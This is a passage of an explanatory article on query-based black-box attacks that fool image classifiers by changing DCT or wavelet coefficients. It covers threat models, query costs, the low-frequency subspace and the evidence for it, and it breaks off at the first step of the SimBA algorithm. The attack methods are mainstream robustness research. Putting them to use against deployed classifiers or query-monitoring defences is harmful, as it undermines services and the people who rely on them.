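# Query-based black-box attacks on image classifiers that change frequency or other transform coefficients

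## What is a query-based attack on transform coefficients?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "barbershop". An adversarial image is a copy of a correctly classified image, with small changes chosen so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still see the same dog or barbershop. The difference between the copy and the original is the perturbation. In a query-based attack, the attacker finds a perturbation by sending altered images to the classifier and using each answer to decide what to try next.

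Some query-based attacks first rewrite the image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, such as cosine waves of different frequencies, and then search for changes to the weights, which are called transform coefficients. Many other query-based attacks search for changes to the pixels directly.

### What the attacker sends and what comes back

The threat model sets out what the attacker knows and can do. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's architecture and learned weights, and can compute how each pixel influences the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only use the classifier from outside, as a customer of an online service would. Vassilev's slides on attacks against machine learning for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology list the attacker's knowledge separately from the attacker's capabilities, which include query access. A query-based attack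 needs query access but almost no knowledge of the model.

*A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (Bhambri, Muku and colleagues, 2019) defines a query as sending one input to the model and observing its output. How much the attacker learns from a query depends on that output. If the service returns confidence scores, usually a probability for each class, the attacker can use a score-based attack. When the score for "dog" drops from 0.91 to 0.90, the attacker knows that the last change was worth keeping, even though the label is still "dog". If the service returns only the predicted class, the attack has to be label-only (often called "hard-label" or "decision-based"), and nearly every small change to the image leaves the label unchanged.

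Whether an attacker can realistically expect to see scores or only labels depends on the service. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, treat label-only access as the most practical setting, arguing that commercial and medical systems withhold their scores because of privacy and limited mobile resources. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, based their attack on scores because services such as Google Cloud Vision returned them, although Google's service gave probabilities only for a short list of top concepts.

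Queries cost money. Google Cloud charges for its vision service by the image and bills separately for each feature applied to an image. At the 2019 price of $1.50 for 1,000 queries, Guo, Gardner and their co-authors put the cost of some competing attacks at up to $150 per image, or 100,000 queries. Queries also take time, since an attacker who uses each answer to choose the next query has to wait for that answer. At ten queries a second, 100,000 of them take nearly three hours. A provider can also cap the number of queries per customer, or record past queries and check them for signs of an attack in progress, as the Blacklight defence does. An attack that needs a few hundred queries is therefore a different kind of threat from one that needs 100,000, even if both succeed.

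### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its correct class, $h$ for the classifier and $\delta$ for the perturbation. Guo, Gardner and their co-authors state the score-based problem as

$$\min_{\delta}\ \ell_y(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_2<\rho,\quad \text{queries}\le B .$$

Here $\ell_y$ is the loss, which falls as the classifier's confidence in class $y$ falls. The limit $\rho$ keeps the perturbation small, and $B$ is the query budget for one image. In an untargeted attack, where any wrong class will do, the simplest loss is the probability of the correct class, $p_h(y\mid x+\delta)$. In a targeted attack, which aims at a class $y'$ chosen beforehand, the simplest loss is $-p_h(y'\mid x+\delta)$, so lowering it raises the probability of $y'$. The attacker does not need to find the true minimum and can stop at the first image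 that produces the desired error.

Some attacks instead use a margin loss, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The scores are usually logits, the raw outputs that a network converts to probabilities in its last step. When that step is the standard softmax function, the difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities, so an attacker who receives only probabilities can also compute the margin loss.

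With labels alone there is no smoothly varying loss to lower. The answer stays constant until the image crosses the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the predicted class changes. Label-only attacks therefore usually turn the problem around. The attacker starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, often one that looks nothing like the original, and moves it towards the original while keeping it on the wrong side of the boundary:

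$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x+\delta)\ne y .$$

This kind of attack starts with a misclassified image, so it counts as successful only if the perturbation becomes small enough before the query budget runs out.

### How large is a perturbation?

Two measures of size recur throughout the literature. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all pixels and colour channels, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value:

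$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_k \delta_k^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_k|\delta_k| .$$

The L2 and L∞ norms are both imperfect measures of how noticeable a perturbation $\delta$ is to a person, and they can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. For $N$ pixel values, the L2 norm lies between $\|\delta\|_\infty$, when only one value changes, and $\sqrt{N}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$, when every value changes by the maximum amount.

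Some papers report mean squared error (MSE) instead, which is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers trained on the ImageNet photo collection, has $3\times224\times224=150{,}528$ values. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.001 thus corresponds to

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{0.001\times150{,}528}\approx 12.27 .$$

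*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) counts a label-only attack as successful if the mean squared error is at most 0.001. This is a typical change of about 0.032 per value, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The same error gives a smaller L2 norm on a smaller image, and for a 32 by 32 colour image the norm is 1.75.

### The discrete cosine transform

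The discrete cosine transform (DCT) is the best-known way of rewriting an image as a sum of waves, and the JPEG format relies on it. Take one colour channel $X$ of $d$ by $d$ pixels, with $X_{i,j}$ the value in row $i$ and column $j$, both counted from 0 to $d-1$. The appendix of *RobPI* (2026), a paper on protecting private inference services from malicious clients, sets out the transform in full. It becomes shorter with a symbol for the one-dimensional wave of frequency $m$:

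$$w_m(i)=\alpha_m\cos\frac{\pi(2i+1)m}{2d},\qquad \alpha_0=\sqrt{1/d},\quad \alpha_m=\sqrt{2/d}\ \text{ for } m\ge1 .$$

To find a coefficient, one multiplies each pixel by the value of one wave at its row and of another at its column, and adds up the products:

$$V_{m,n}=\sum_{i,j}X_{i,j}\,w_m(i)\,w_n(j).$$

$V_{m,n}$ is the coefficient for the wave with vertical frequency $m$ and horizontal frequency $n$. Low values of $m$ and $n$ produce broad gradients of light and dark, while high values produce fine ripples. $V_{0,0}$ is the coefficient for a flat pattern and equals $d$ times the average brightness. The factors $\alpha_m$ and $\alpha_n$ scale each pattern to length one.

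The inverse transform adds the weighted waves up again, with $m$ and $n$ also running from 0 to $d-1$, and recovers the image exactly:

$$X_{i,j}=\sum_{m,n}V_{m,n}\,w_m(i)\,w_n(j).$$

For a colour image, one applies both formulas to each channel separately.

The transform preserves the L2 norm. To see why, take two one-dimensional waves of frequencies $m$ and $n$, leave out the factors $\alpha_m$ and $\alpha_n$ for the moment, multiply the cosines together point by point and add up the products. The identity $\cos a\cos b=\tfrac12[\cos(a-b)+\cos(a+b)]$ turns this into two sums of the form $\sum_i\cos\frac{\pi(2i+1)k}{2d}$, with $k=m-n$ and $k=m+n$. Such a sum is zero for every whole number $k$ between 1 and $2d-1$, and its sign-reversed twin $-k$ gives the same cosines. So two waves of different frequency are perpendicular. For $m=n\ge1$ the total is $d/2$, and for $m=n=0$ it is $d$; multiplying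 by $\alpha_m^2$ gives 1 in both cases. The two-dimensional patterns are products of these waves and inherit both properties, which makes them an orthonormal basis: mutually perpendicular patterns of length one that together describe every image. When one squares the inverse formula and sums over the pixels, all the cross terms vanish and what remains is

$$\sum_{i,j}X_{i,j}^2=\sum_{m,n}V_{m,n}^2 .$$

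Since the transform is linear, the same holds for a perturbation. If an attacker changes the coefficients by an L2 norm of 3, the pixels also change by an L2 norm of 3, so the attacker can keep to the limit $\rho$ without transforming back to check. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the attacker may have to clip some of them afterwards, but if the original image is valid, clipping cannot make the perturbation larger. The transform does not generally preserve the L-infinity norm.

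An orthonormal transform is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, so it does not change the distribution of random noise that favours no direction. Guo, Frank and Weinberger point out that drawing a random perturbation of fixed length from the full set of DCT coefficients is identical to drawing it in pixel space. Switching to the DCT therefore saves no queries for an attack built on such noise. Any saving has to come from choosing which coefficients to change.

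Attackers usually select the low-frequency subspace. The attacker picks a frequency ratio $r$, allows only the coefficients with $m$ and $n$ below $rd$ to change, and sets the perturbation's other coefficients to zero. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and $r=1/8$, this leaves the top left 28 by 28 corner of each channel, or 2,352 coefficients instead of 150,528. Attacks of very different design share this step, including *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025), which moves a whole population of candidate perturbations at once. A smaller search space helps only if it still contains adversarial images, and Guo, Frank and Weinberger found that random changes confined to the low-frequency subspace fool a classifier more often than random changes of equal size to all pixels.

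### One coefficient against one pixel

A 4 by 4 grey image is small enough to work through by hand. Let every pixel be 0.5 and raise the coefficient $V_{0,1}$ by 0.4. This coefficient belongs to the slowest horizontal wave, which is constant down each column. With $d=4$, $\alpha_0=0.5$ and $\alpha_1\approx0.707$, the pattern has the values

$$0.327,\quad 0.135,\quad -0.135,\quad -0.327$$

in every row. Multiplying by 0.4 and adding the result to the image turns each row from four equal values of 0.5 into

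$$0.631,\quad 0.554,\quad 0.446,\quad 0.369 .$$

All sixteen pixels have changed, none by more than 0.131, and the image now fades gradually from lighter to darker. The sixteen squared changes add up to 0.16, so the L2 norm of the change is 0.4, the same as the change in the coefficient.

A change with the same L2 norm can instead raise a single pixel from 0.5 to 0.9 and leave the other fifteen as they were, which produces a bright dot on a grey field. If that pixel is in the top left corner, all sixteen DCT coefficients change, each by at most 0.171.

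The contrast grows with the size of the image. In a 224 by 224 channel, no DCT pattern has a value above $2/224$, so changing one coefficient by 0.2 changes no pixel by more than 0.0018, which is less than half of one brightness step in an 8-bit image file. Changing a single pixel value by 0.2 moves it 51 steps. However, if the attacker has to save the image as an 8-bit file before sending it, rounding erases the change to a single coefficient. Changes to several coefficients have to add up before the file differs from the original.

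### Wavelets and sparsity

Wavelets are small patches of ripple, each confined to one neighbourhood of the image and one band of frequencies. They differ from DCT waves, which have a definite frequency but run across the whole image, and from single pixels, which have a definite location but no frequency. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, replaces the four pixel values in each 2 by 2 block with a scaled average and three scaled differences (left against right, top against bottom, and one diagonal against the other). The averages form a half-size version of the image, the LL sub-band, and the differences form three further sub-bands, LH, HL and HH. *Trans-defense* (2025), a paper on removing adversarial noise, calls the LL values approximation coefficients and the others detail coefficients. Applying the same step to the LL sub-band yields patterns that are twice as wide and vary more slowly.

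In the 4 by 4 example, a Haar wavelet falls between the pixel and the cosine wave:

| Change of 0.4 to | Pixels that move | Largest change to a pixel | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| one pixel | 1 of 16 | 0.400 | 0.4 |
| one Haar difference in a 2 by 2 block | 4 of 16 | 0.200 | 0.4 |
| the DCT coefficient $V_{0,1}$ | 16 of 16 | 0.131 | 0.4 |
| the DCT coefficient $V_{0,0}$ | 16 of 16 | 0.100 | 0.4 |

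The Haar transform, like the DCT, preserves the L2 norm. Some other wavelet transforms do not preserve it exactly, and some ways of handling the image's edges also change the norm, so an attacker may have to measure the perturbation in pixel space.

An image is sparse in a transform when a few large coefficients describe most of it and the others are close to zero. Photographs tend to be sparse in both the DCT and wavelet transforms, which is what makes compression possible: JPEG and its successor JPEG 2000 spend their storage on the coefficients that matter and little or none on the rest. For a perturbation the word has a related meaning, namely that only a few coefficients change. Cai, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *A Zeroth-Order Block Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Huge-Scale Black-Box Optimization*, wrote this preference into the attack itself. They searched for a change $\delta$ to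 the wavelet coefficients that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ f\big(\mathrm{IWT}(\mathrm{WT}(x)+\delta)\big)+\lambda\|\delta\|_0 ,$$

where WT and IWT are the wavelet transform and its inverse, $f$ is the adversarial loss, $\|\delta\|_0$ counts the coefficients that change, and $\lambda$ sets the price of each one. The inverse transform spreads the few changes over many pixels, and in their view this looks more natural than an equally sparse change to the pixels themselves. They also tried changing only the coefficients that are large in the given image. Such largest-coefficient selection differs from the low-frequency kind, because an image with strong edges or texture has some of its largest coefficients at middle and high frequencies.

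### Attacks that look similar

Several related families of attack use the same vocabulary, including transfer attacks. In a transfer attack, the attacker has full access to a substitute model that imitates the target, computes a perturbation on it, and sends the finished image to the target in the hope that the error carries over. Some transfer attacks also use transforms. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes an attack on commercial models that handle both images and text. It applies the DCT to a network's internal descriptions of image patches and filters the gradients that guide the perturbation, to make the result transfer better rather than to save queries. Transfer attacks depend on the substitute resembling the target. According to Liu and colleagues, methods that rely on a substitute lose much of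 their strength when its architecture differs from the target's, for example when one is a convolutional network and the other a transformer. Some attacks combine the two approaches and use a substitute to help choose which queries to send.

Other frequency attacks need the target's own gradients. Anshumaan et al. (2020), in *WaveTransform*, add noise to chosen wavelet sub-bands and adjust it step by step to raise the network's loss, which Cai and colleagues class as a white-box attack. *Adversarial Attacks with Time-Scale Representations* (2021) states the attack problem in terms of wavelet detail coefficients and notes that the statement holds for both white-box and black-box attacks. The two settings differ in how hard it is to get gradients. An attacker with access to the network can compute the gradient for every pixel in one backward pass, and the DCT of that gradient is the gradient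 for every coefficient. An attacker without access can estimate the slope along one coefficient by nudging it up and then down, which takes two queries. A single step therefore takes 301,056 queries for all 150,528 coefficients, or 4,704 for the 2,352 in the low-frequency corner. Even 4,704 queries is high for one step, and practical attacks use much rougher information.

The phrase "sparse attack" can mislead because it commonly means an attack that alters only a few pixels, which is how *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses it for the Pixel Flip attack. A perturbation with few non-zero DCT coefficients is sparse in a different sense and usually changes every pixel. Guo and colleagues ran their score-based attack both ways. Searching over pixels produced scattered sharp dots, while searching over DCT coefficients produced a faint pattern across the whole image.

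## Why are low-frequency changes more likely to fool a classifier?

Restricting an attack to low frequencies shrinks the search space, to 1/64 of its size at $r=1/8$, and leaves only perturbations that vary slowly across the image. If the attack needs fewer queries because the space is smaller, any other set of equally many orthogonal patterns should work just as well. If it needs fewer because the classifier reacts more strongly to slowly varying patterns than to fine ones, the choice of patterns matters, and the advantage could disappear on a classifier that relies on fine detail.

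In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo and colleagues give both explanations. They argue that black-box attacks need many queries because the attacks sample randomly in a space with very many dimensions. They also suppose that convolutional networks learn to respond especially to low frequencies, because these hold most of the recognisable content in photographs.

### How much can a smaller space save?

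A short calculation separates the two ideas. It does not come from any of the studies cited here, and it assumes that the loss is nearly linear for small changes. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the original image, which lists the slope of the loss along each of the $d$ pixel values. A small step of length $\varepsilon$ in a direction $u$ of length one then changes the loss by about

$$\varepsilon\, g\cdot u=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_2\cos\theta ,$$

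where $\theta$ is the angle between the step and the gradient. The attacker does not know $g$ and picks $u$ at random. Positive and negative cosines are equally useful, since the attacker can reverse the step, so the average of $\cos^2\theta$, the squared alignment, is a fair measure of what a random step achieves.

Suppose the attacker draws $u$ from an $m$-dimensional subspace with orthonormal basis $e_1,\dots,e_m$, and write $u=\sum_i u_i e_i$. The draw favours no direction within the subspace, so each $u_i^2$ averages $1/m$ and the products of different components average zero. Hence

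$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g\cdot u)^2\big]=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}(g\cdot e_i)^2=\frac{s}{m}\,\|g\|_2^2 ,$$

where $s$ is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the subspace. The expected squared alignment is $s/m$. In pixel space $m=d$ and $s=1$, which gives $1/d$, so the restriction multiplies the squared alignment by

$$\frac{s/m}{1/d}=\frac{s\,d}{m}.$$

For a 224 by 224 colour image and $r=1/8$, with $d=150{,}528$ and $m=2{,}352$, this is $64s$. If the whole gradient lay in the low-frequency corner, the squared alignment would rise 64-fold and a typical step would change the loss eight times as much. The restriction neither helps nor hurts the attacker at $s=1/64$, or 1.6%, and it hurts the attacker when $s$ is smaller.

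A random subspace of the same size as the low-frequency corner contains, on average, $m/d$ of the squared length of any fixed vector, so $s$ averages 1/64 and the expected gain is exactly 1. In 2,352 dimensions, $s$ varies little from one random subspace to another, with a standard deviation of only about 3% of its mean. Restricting the search to a random subspace gains nothing on average, because the part of the gradient that can be picked up shrinks in the same proportion as the number of directions to try.

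The same arithmetic applies to an attack that estimates the gradient. An attacker who measures the slope along $q$ random perpendicular directions recovers, on average, $q/d$ of the gradient's squared length if the directions are drawn from all of pixel space, and $sq/m$ if they are drawn from the subspace. Once $q$ reaches $m$, the attacker in the subspace has recovered the share $s$, the most that the subspace allows. For a random subspace, $s$ is again about 1/64.

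A restriction also lengthens the smallest perturbation that works. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, give the distance from an image $x$ to the decision boundary of a linear classifier, measured within a subspace, as

$$\frac{|w^{T}x|}{\|Pw\|_2},$$

where $w$ holds the classifier's weights and $P$ projects onto the subspace. The weights play the part of the gradient, so the smallest perturbation in the subspace is $1/\sqrt{s}$ times as long as the smallest one overall. They also built artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which separated the classes. A linear classifier trained on it had a median distance to the boundary of 2.49 along that dimension and 12.08 in one random three-dimensional subspace, where the formula gives about 14 for a subspace with an average share. In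 a random subspace of 2,352 dimensions, an attacker on ImageNet would need a perturbation about eight times as long as the smallest one overall.

### Random noise and the Carlini-Wagner attack

Guo and colleagues tested the low-frequency subspace on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with 1,000 random ImageNet images. They added random noise of a fixed L2 norm from this subspace to each image and checked whether the predicted class changed. They didn't search for effective noise, so the success rate shows how densely adversarial images fill the subspace at that distance. They tried norms up to 20, a typical change of about 13 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel value. Success rose with the norm at every frequency ratio $r$. It was highest around $r=1/8$ over the whole range of norms and lowest at $r=1$, which amounts to ordinary noise in pixel space.

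To learn how much restricting perturbations to low frequencies hinders an attack, Guo and colleagues used a white-box method, the Carlini-Wagner attack. It uses gradient descent to lower a margin loss and the size of the perturbation together, in order to find the smallest change that succeeds. They applied the DCT to each gradient and dropped the coefficients above the cut-off.

| Frequency ratio | Coefficients | Mean squared error | Success rate |
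|---|---|---|---|
| $r=1$ (all pixels) | 150,528 | 0.0000278 | 100% |
| $r=1/8$ | 2,352 | 0.0000694 | 100% |
| $r=1/16$ | 588 | 0.000161 | 95.5% |
| $r=1/32$ | 147 | 0.000156 | 56.0% |

At $r=1/8$ the attack still succeeded on every image, and the error grew by a factor of 2.5, which corresponds to an L2 norm of about 3.2 with the restriction and 2.0 without it. At $r=1/32$ the attack failed on nearly half of the images. The error there is slightly lower than at $r=1/16$, although the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one. This is probably because the average covers only the successes and so leaves out the images that are hardest to attack.

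We can roughly estimate $s$ from these errors. In the linear formula, the squared norm grows by a factor of $1/s$, so a factor of 2.5 implies that about 40% of the gradient's squared length lies in 1/64 of the coefficients. The squared alignment of a random step would then be about 26 times as high as in pixel space, and a typical step would be about five times as effective. If the 2,352 patterns had been random, the same formula would give an error of roughly 0.0018, above the limit of 0.001 that Guo and colleagues set for their label-only attack.

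This estimate is crude. The same reasoning gives a gain of about 44 at $r=1/16$, so random noise should work better in that smaller subspace, but the noise test favoured $r=1/8$. The linear approximation probably fails at these noise sizes. Under that approximation, an image at a typical distance from the boundary would need low-frequency noise with a norm of around 160 to cross it, eight times the largest that Guo and colleagues tried. Their successes must have come from images much closer to the boundary, or from the way the boundary curves. The estimate supports a large gain at $r=1/8$, but it is not reliable enough to determine which frequency ratio is best.

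### Controls that keep the number of dimensions fixed

The noise test compares a small low-frequency space with a large space of all frequencies, so it cannot by itself distinguish between the two explanations. A control has to shrink the space without favouring low frequencies.

Li, Ji and colleagues ran such a control inside a query-based attack in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*. They used the natural evolution strategies attack (NES), which estimates the gradient from the scores of randomly perturbed images, and passed its random perturbations through a projection matrix. The matrix was built from either random Gaussian numbers or low-frequency DCT patterns. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries per image and had to keep the L2 norm of the perturbation within 5. The table gives success rates on 1,000 ImageNet images for three convolutional networks.

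| Classifier | No projection | Random Gaussian projection | Low-frequency projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 52.0% | 50.7% | 79.2% |
| VGG-16 | 60.7% | 59.0% | 78.3% |
| Inception V3 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 48.7% |

The Gaussian projection had almost no effect, as expected from the alignment calculation. Out of 1,000 images, the attack on ResNet-50 succeeded on 13 fewer with the Gaussian projection than without a projection, and on 272 more with the low-frequency one. It used an average of 1,521 queries per image, including failures, without a projection, 1,511 with the Gaussian one and 1,125 with the low-frequency one. The full attack that Li and colleagues built on this projection also adds a search strategy, but this comparison changes only the projection.

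In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) compared attacks that could change only low, only middle, only high or only randomly chosen DCT coefficients in images of 299 by 299 pixels. The four sets were equal in size, and in one setting each held about 18% of the coefficients. In that setting, the low set was the 128 by 128 low-frequency corner of the coefficient grid. By the formulas in their appendix, the high set held the coefficients whose vertical or horizontal frequency is among the top 29 or so, and even the middle set held only coefficients with at least one frequency above about 191. The random set kept whole rows and columns of the grid, and they averaged its results over three draws.

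The low-frequency set beat the other three in every comparison. Smoothing the perturbation, or shrinking it and enlarging it again, gave similar results, as expected if the low-frequency patterns themselves are responsible. However, these were white-box and transfer attacks that computed gradients and limited the L-infinity norm. The experiments show which coefficients help change the classifier's answer, but they did not measure how many queries an attack needs.

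Sharma and colleagues also found that on NASNet, an undefended network, the low-frequency attack did worse than the unrestricted attack. The alignment calculation accounts for this result, which seems to conflict with the sensitivity explanation. An attacker who can compute the gradient already steps in the best direction, and a restriction can only remove part of that step. An attacker with few queries knows very little about the gradient, so it helps to search a subspace that contains 40% of the gradient in 1/64 of the dimensions. A low-frequency restriction can therefore reduce the number of queries a query-based attack needs, yet weaken a white-box attack on the same classifier. Against defended models, the restriction helped even attacks that used gradients, because the defences had left the models vulnerable to low-frequency changes.

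### Why did the restriction shrink some perturbations?

Li and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict the Carlini-Wagner test. They ran a different white-box attack, the basic iterative method, with and without the low-frequency restriction. It succeeded on every image both times, but with the restriction the average L2 norm of the perturbation fell from 4.03 to 2.06 on ResNet-50, from 3.90 to 1.70 on VGG-16, and from 5.00 to 1.86 on Inception V3. They call this consistent with the work of Guo and colleagues, but Guo and colleagues found that the restriction makes the smallest perturbations larger.

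Both results can be right, because the basic iterative method takes repeated steps of a set size in the direction that raises the loss, without looking for the smallest perturbation. The unrestricted attack can also use every low-frequency perturbation, so if one with a norm near 2 succeeds, a perturbation with a norm of 4 is larger than necessary. The figure of 5.00 for Inception V3 also suggests this. It equals the limit that Li and colleagues set in their black-box experiments, so the attack may have used the full perturbation it was allowed.

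The length of the steps may explain the difference. The method usually moves every coordinate up or down by the same amount $\alpha$, depending on the sign of the slope. A step is therefore $\alpha\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx388\alpha$ long over all pixels, but only about $39\alpha$ over the 1,500 coefficients that Li and colleagues chose for ResNet-50. With the same $\alpha$, the restricted attack approaches the boundary in much shorter steps and overshoots it by less. The smaller norms are therefore not evidence that the boundary is closer within the low-frequency subspace. The Carlini-Wagner figures are a better measure of that distance.

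### Sensitivity depends on the training data

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured the distance to the decision boundary directly, in blocks of DCT coefficients from the lowest frequencies to the highest. All blocks had the same number of dimensions, so size could not explain any difference between them. The researchers used DeepFool, a white-box attack, to find the shortest perturbation within each block that reached the boundary. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the boundary was close along low frequencies and far away along high ones. A network trained on handwritten digits showed the same pattern. The differences disappeared when the researchers repeated the measurement in a random orthonormal basis.

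The pattern could come from the architecture, since convolutional networks average over neighbouring pixels. One experiment tested this by reversing the DCT coefficients of every ImageNet image, which swapped low frequencies with high ones, and training a new ResNet-50 on the result. The images look like noise to a person, but the network still reached 68.1% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for the standard version. Its decision boundary was now close to the images along high frequencies and far from them along low ones, though the pattern was not an exact mirror image of the original. Because the architecture had stayed the same, the data must account for most of the effect. A network becomes sensitive to the frequencies that helped it tell the training classes apart.

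On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes, the distances were nearly the same at all frequencies. By the alignment calculation, the low-frequency corner then holds little more than its proportional share of the gradient, so an attacker who changes only those frequencies should save few queries or none. Further tests confirmed that networks use the fine detail in these small images. A DenseNet-121 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 scored only 27% on test images without their high frequencies, while one trained on such filtered images from the start scored about 90%. Under the same filtering, a ResNet-18 scored 47% and a VGG-19 scored 61%, so architecture makes some difference even when the training data are the same.

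Sharma and colleagues had already found that restricting their white-box attack to low frequencies made it less successful on CIFAR-10. Against a network that had undergone adversarial training, meaning training on adversarial images, the attack succeeded on 54.6% of images with all frequencies, 46.4% with a 16 by 16 corner and 26.5% with a 4 by 4 corner. They argued that images this small lack a rich range of frequencies. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, tested that explanation by shrinking images from ImageNet and from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of it, and training new networks on them. The frequency pattern stayed much the same, so image size alone cannot be the cause.

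Maiya and colleagues mainly measured the DCT of the gradient during a white-box attack, averaged over many images. The largest values were towards high frequencies for normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, but at low to middle frequencies for ImageNet and TinyImageNet. This difference held for two architectures and for limits on either the L2 or the L-infinity norm. They also trained networks on images after deleting 90% of the coefficients in the lowest quarter of the frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet.

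Maiya and colleagues define "low" frequency more broadly than attackers do. They number 64 frequencies in the order of JPEG's 8 by 8 blocks and call the first 32 low. The slowest non-constant wave in such a block repeats every 16 pixels, and the waves kept at $r=1/8$ in a 224-pixel image are all slower than that. The study's ImageNet result is consistent with a bias towards low frequencies, but it does not isolate the small range of frequencies that attackers search.

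The training method, as well as the data, affects which frequencies a network is sensitive to. Maiya and colleagues report that adversarial training made CIFAR-10 networks sensitive to low frequencies instead of high ones. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that it increased the distance to the decision boundary most along high frequencies on every dataset they tried.

### Do adversarial perturbations lie at high frequencies?

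In *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) make the strongest opposing claim, that networks' reliance on high frequencies makes them vulnerable. They attacked a VGG-19 with 200 CIFAR-10 images and compared the DCT coefficients before and after. Three white-box attacks and one query-based attack, the score-based method of Guo, Gardner and colleagues, all seemed to change mostly middle and high frequencies.

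For CIFAR-10 this fits the other evidence, but their measure exaggerates it because it divides the change in each coefficient by the coefficient's original value. High-frequency coefficients in photographs are usually tiny, so the same change looks much larger there. Adding 0.1 to a coefficient of 10 counts as a 1% change, while adding 0.1 to a coefficient of 0.01 counts as 1,000%. A score-based attack that alters scattered single pixels spreads its change over all frequencies, so on this measure it would appear to favour high frequencies whatever the classifier had learned.

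They also offer a theoretical reason why attackers should prefer high frequencies. They prove that the sum of the absolute pixel changes (the L1 norm) is at least as large as the change in the image's constant component. But this bound covers only that one coefficient, and few of these attacks limit the L1 norm. An orthonormal transform preserves the L2 norm, so changing a coefficient by a given amount changes the image by the same L2 distance at every frequency.

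A perturbation's spectrum also depends on how the attack builds it. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes an image in the compressed representation of an image generator, then decodes the result into pixels. Its perturbations are concentrated near the lowest frequencies because the decoder makes the changes smoother, while attacks that follow pixel gradients keep much more high-frequency content. The spectra of finished perturbations are therefore weaker evidence about a classifier than tests with equal-sized perturbations at chosen frequencies.

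### Vision transformers and multimodal models

Most of this evidence concerns convolutional networks. Vision transformers split an image into patches and combine information from all of them, so they could well respond to frequencies differently. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*. They made adversarial images with four white-box attacks, then removed all frequencies above a cut-off, which they raised step by step.

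As higher frequencies were added back to the filtered adversarial images, the accuracy of the convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. At low cut-offs, these networks classified adversarial images no less accurately than ordinary images filtered the same way. For three transformers (ViT, Swin and DeiT), accuracy was already 10 to 20 percentage points lower on adversarial images than on ordinary ones at low and middle frequencies. The attacks on transformers therefore got part of their effect from frequencies that contributed almost nothing to the attacks on convolutional networks.

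If this carries over to full-size images, low-frequency searches should suit transformers at least as well as convolutional networks. But Chen and colleagues used small images, from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and for convolutional networks on Tiny ImageNet they place the harmful frequencies higher than Maiya and colleagues do. Their method may explain part of the disagreement. A heavily filtered image is hard to classify even without an attack, so at the lowest cut-offs an attack can reduce accuracy only a little further. They avoided this problem in another test, on CIFAR-10, by filling in the missing high frequencies from the original image. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 then fell gradually, with no sharp threshold, as they included more adversarial frequencies.

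Evidence from models that take both images and text is more mixed. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses a method from the study of human vision to measure how well a model detects patterns of different frequencies. Adding noise of equal mean squared error at one frequency at a time reduced classification accuracy most where the model's sensitivity peaked. This result held for both models tested and supports a general form of the sensitivity explanation, in which the damage depends on the frequencies a particular model responds to, which need not be the lowest.

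*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) goes further and rejects a pure low-frequency bias for vision-language models. When each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, a white-box attack succeeded on 79% of 400 samples using low frequencies and 82% using high frequencies. Both bands therefore contain adversarial images, but an attack with full gradients can find them even where they are rare, so these success rates are little guide to how many queries a black-box attack needs. The paper's noise experiments are more relevant to query-based attacks, which also begin with random changes. Low-frequency, high-frequency and full-spectrum noise all made the models' answers about equally unstable, whereas Guo and colleagues found a clear advantage for low frequencies on ResNet-50.

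## How does the simplest coefficient-by-coefficient attack work?

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, by Guo and colleagues, presents SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack), which changes one coefficient of an image at a time by a fixed amount and keeps the change if the classifier becomes less confident in the correct class. The method fits into fewer than 20 lines of code.

### The algorithm

SimBA starts from an image $x$ with correct class $y$, a set $Q$ of orthonormal patterns and a step size $\epsilon$. The perturbation $\delta$ is zero at first, and one query gives the starting score $p_h(y\mid x)$. The attack then repeats these steps:

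1. Draw a random pattern $q$ from those in $Q$ that it has not used yet.
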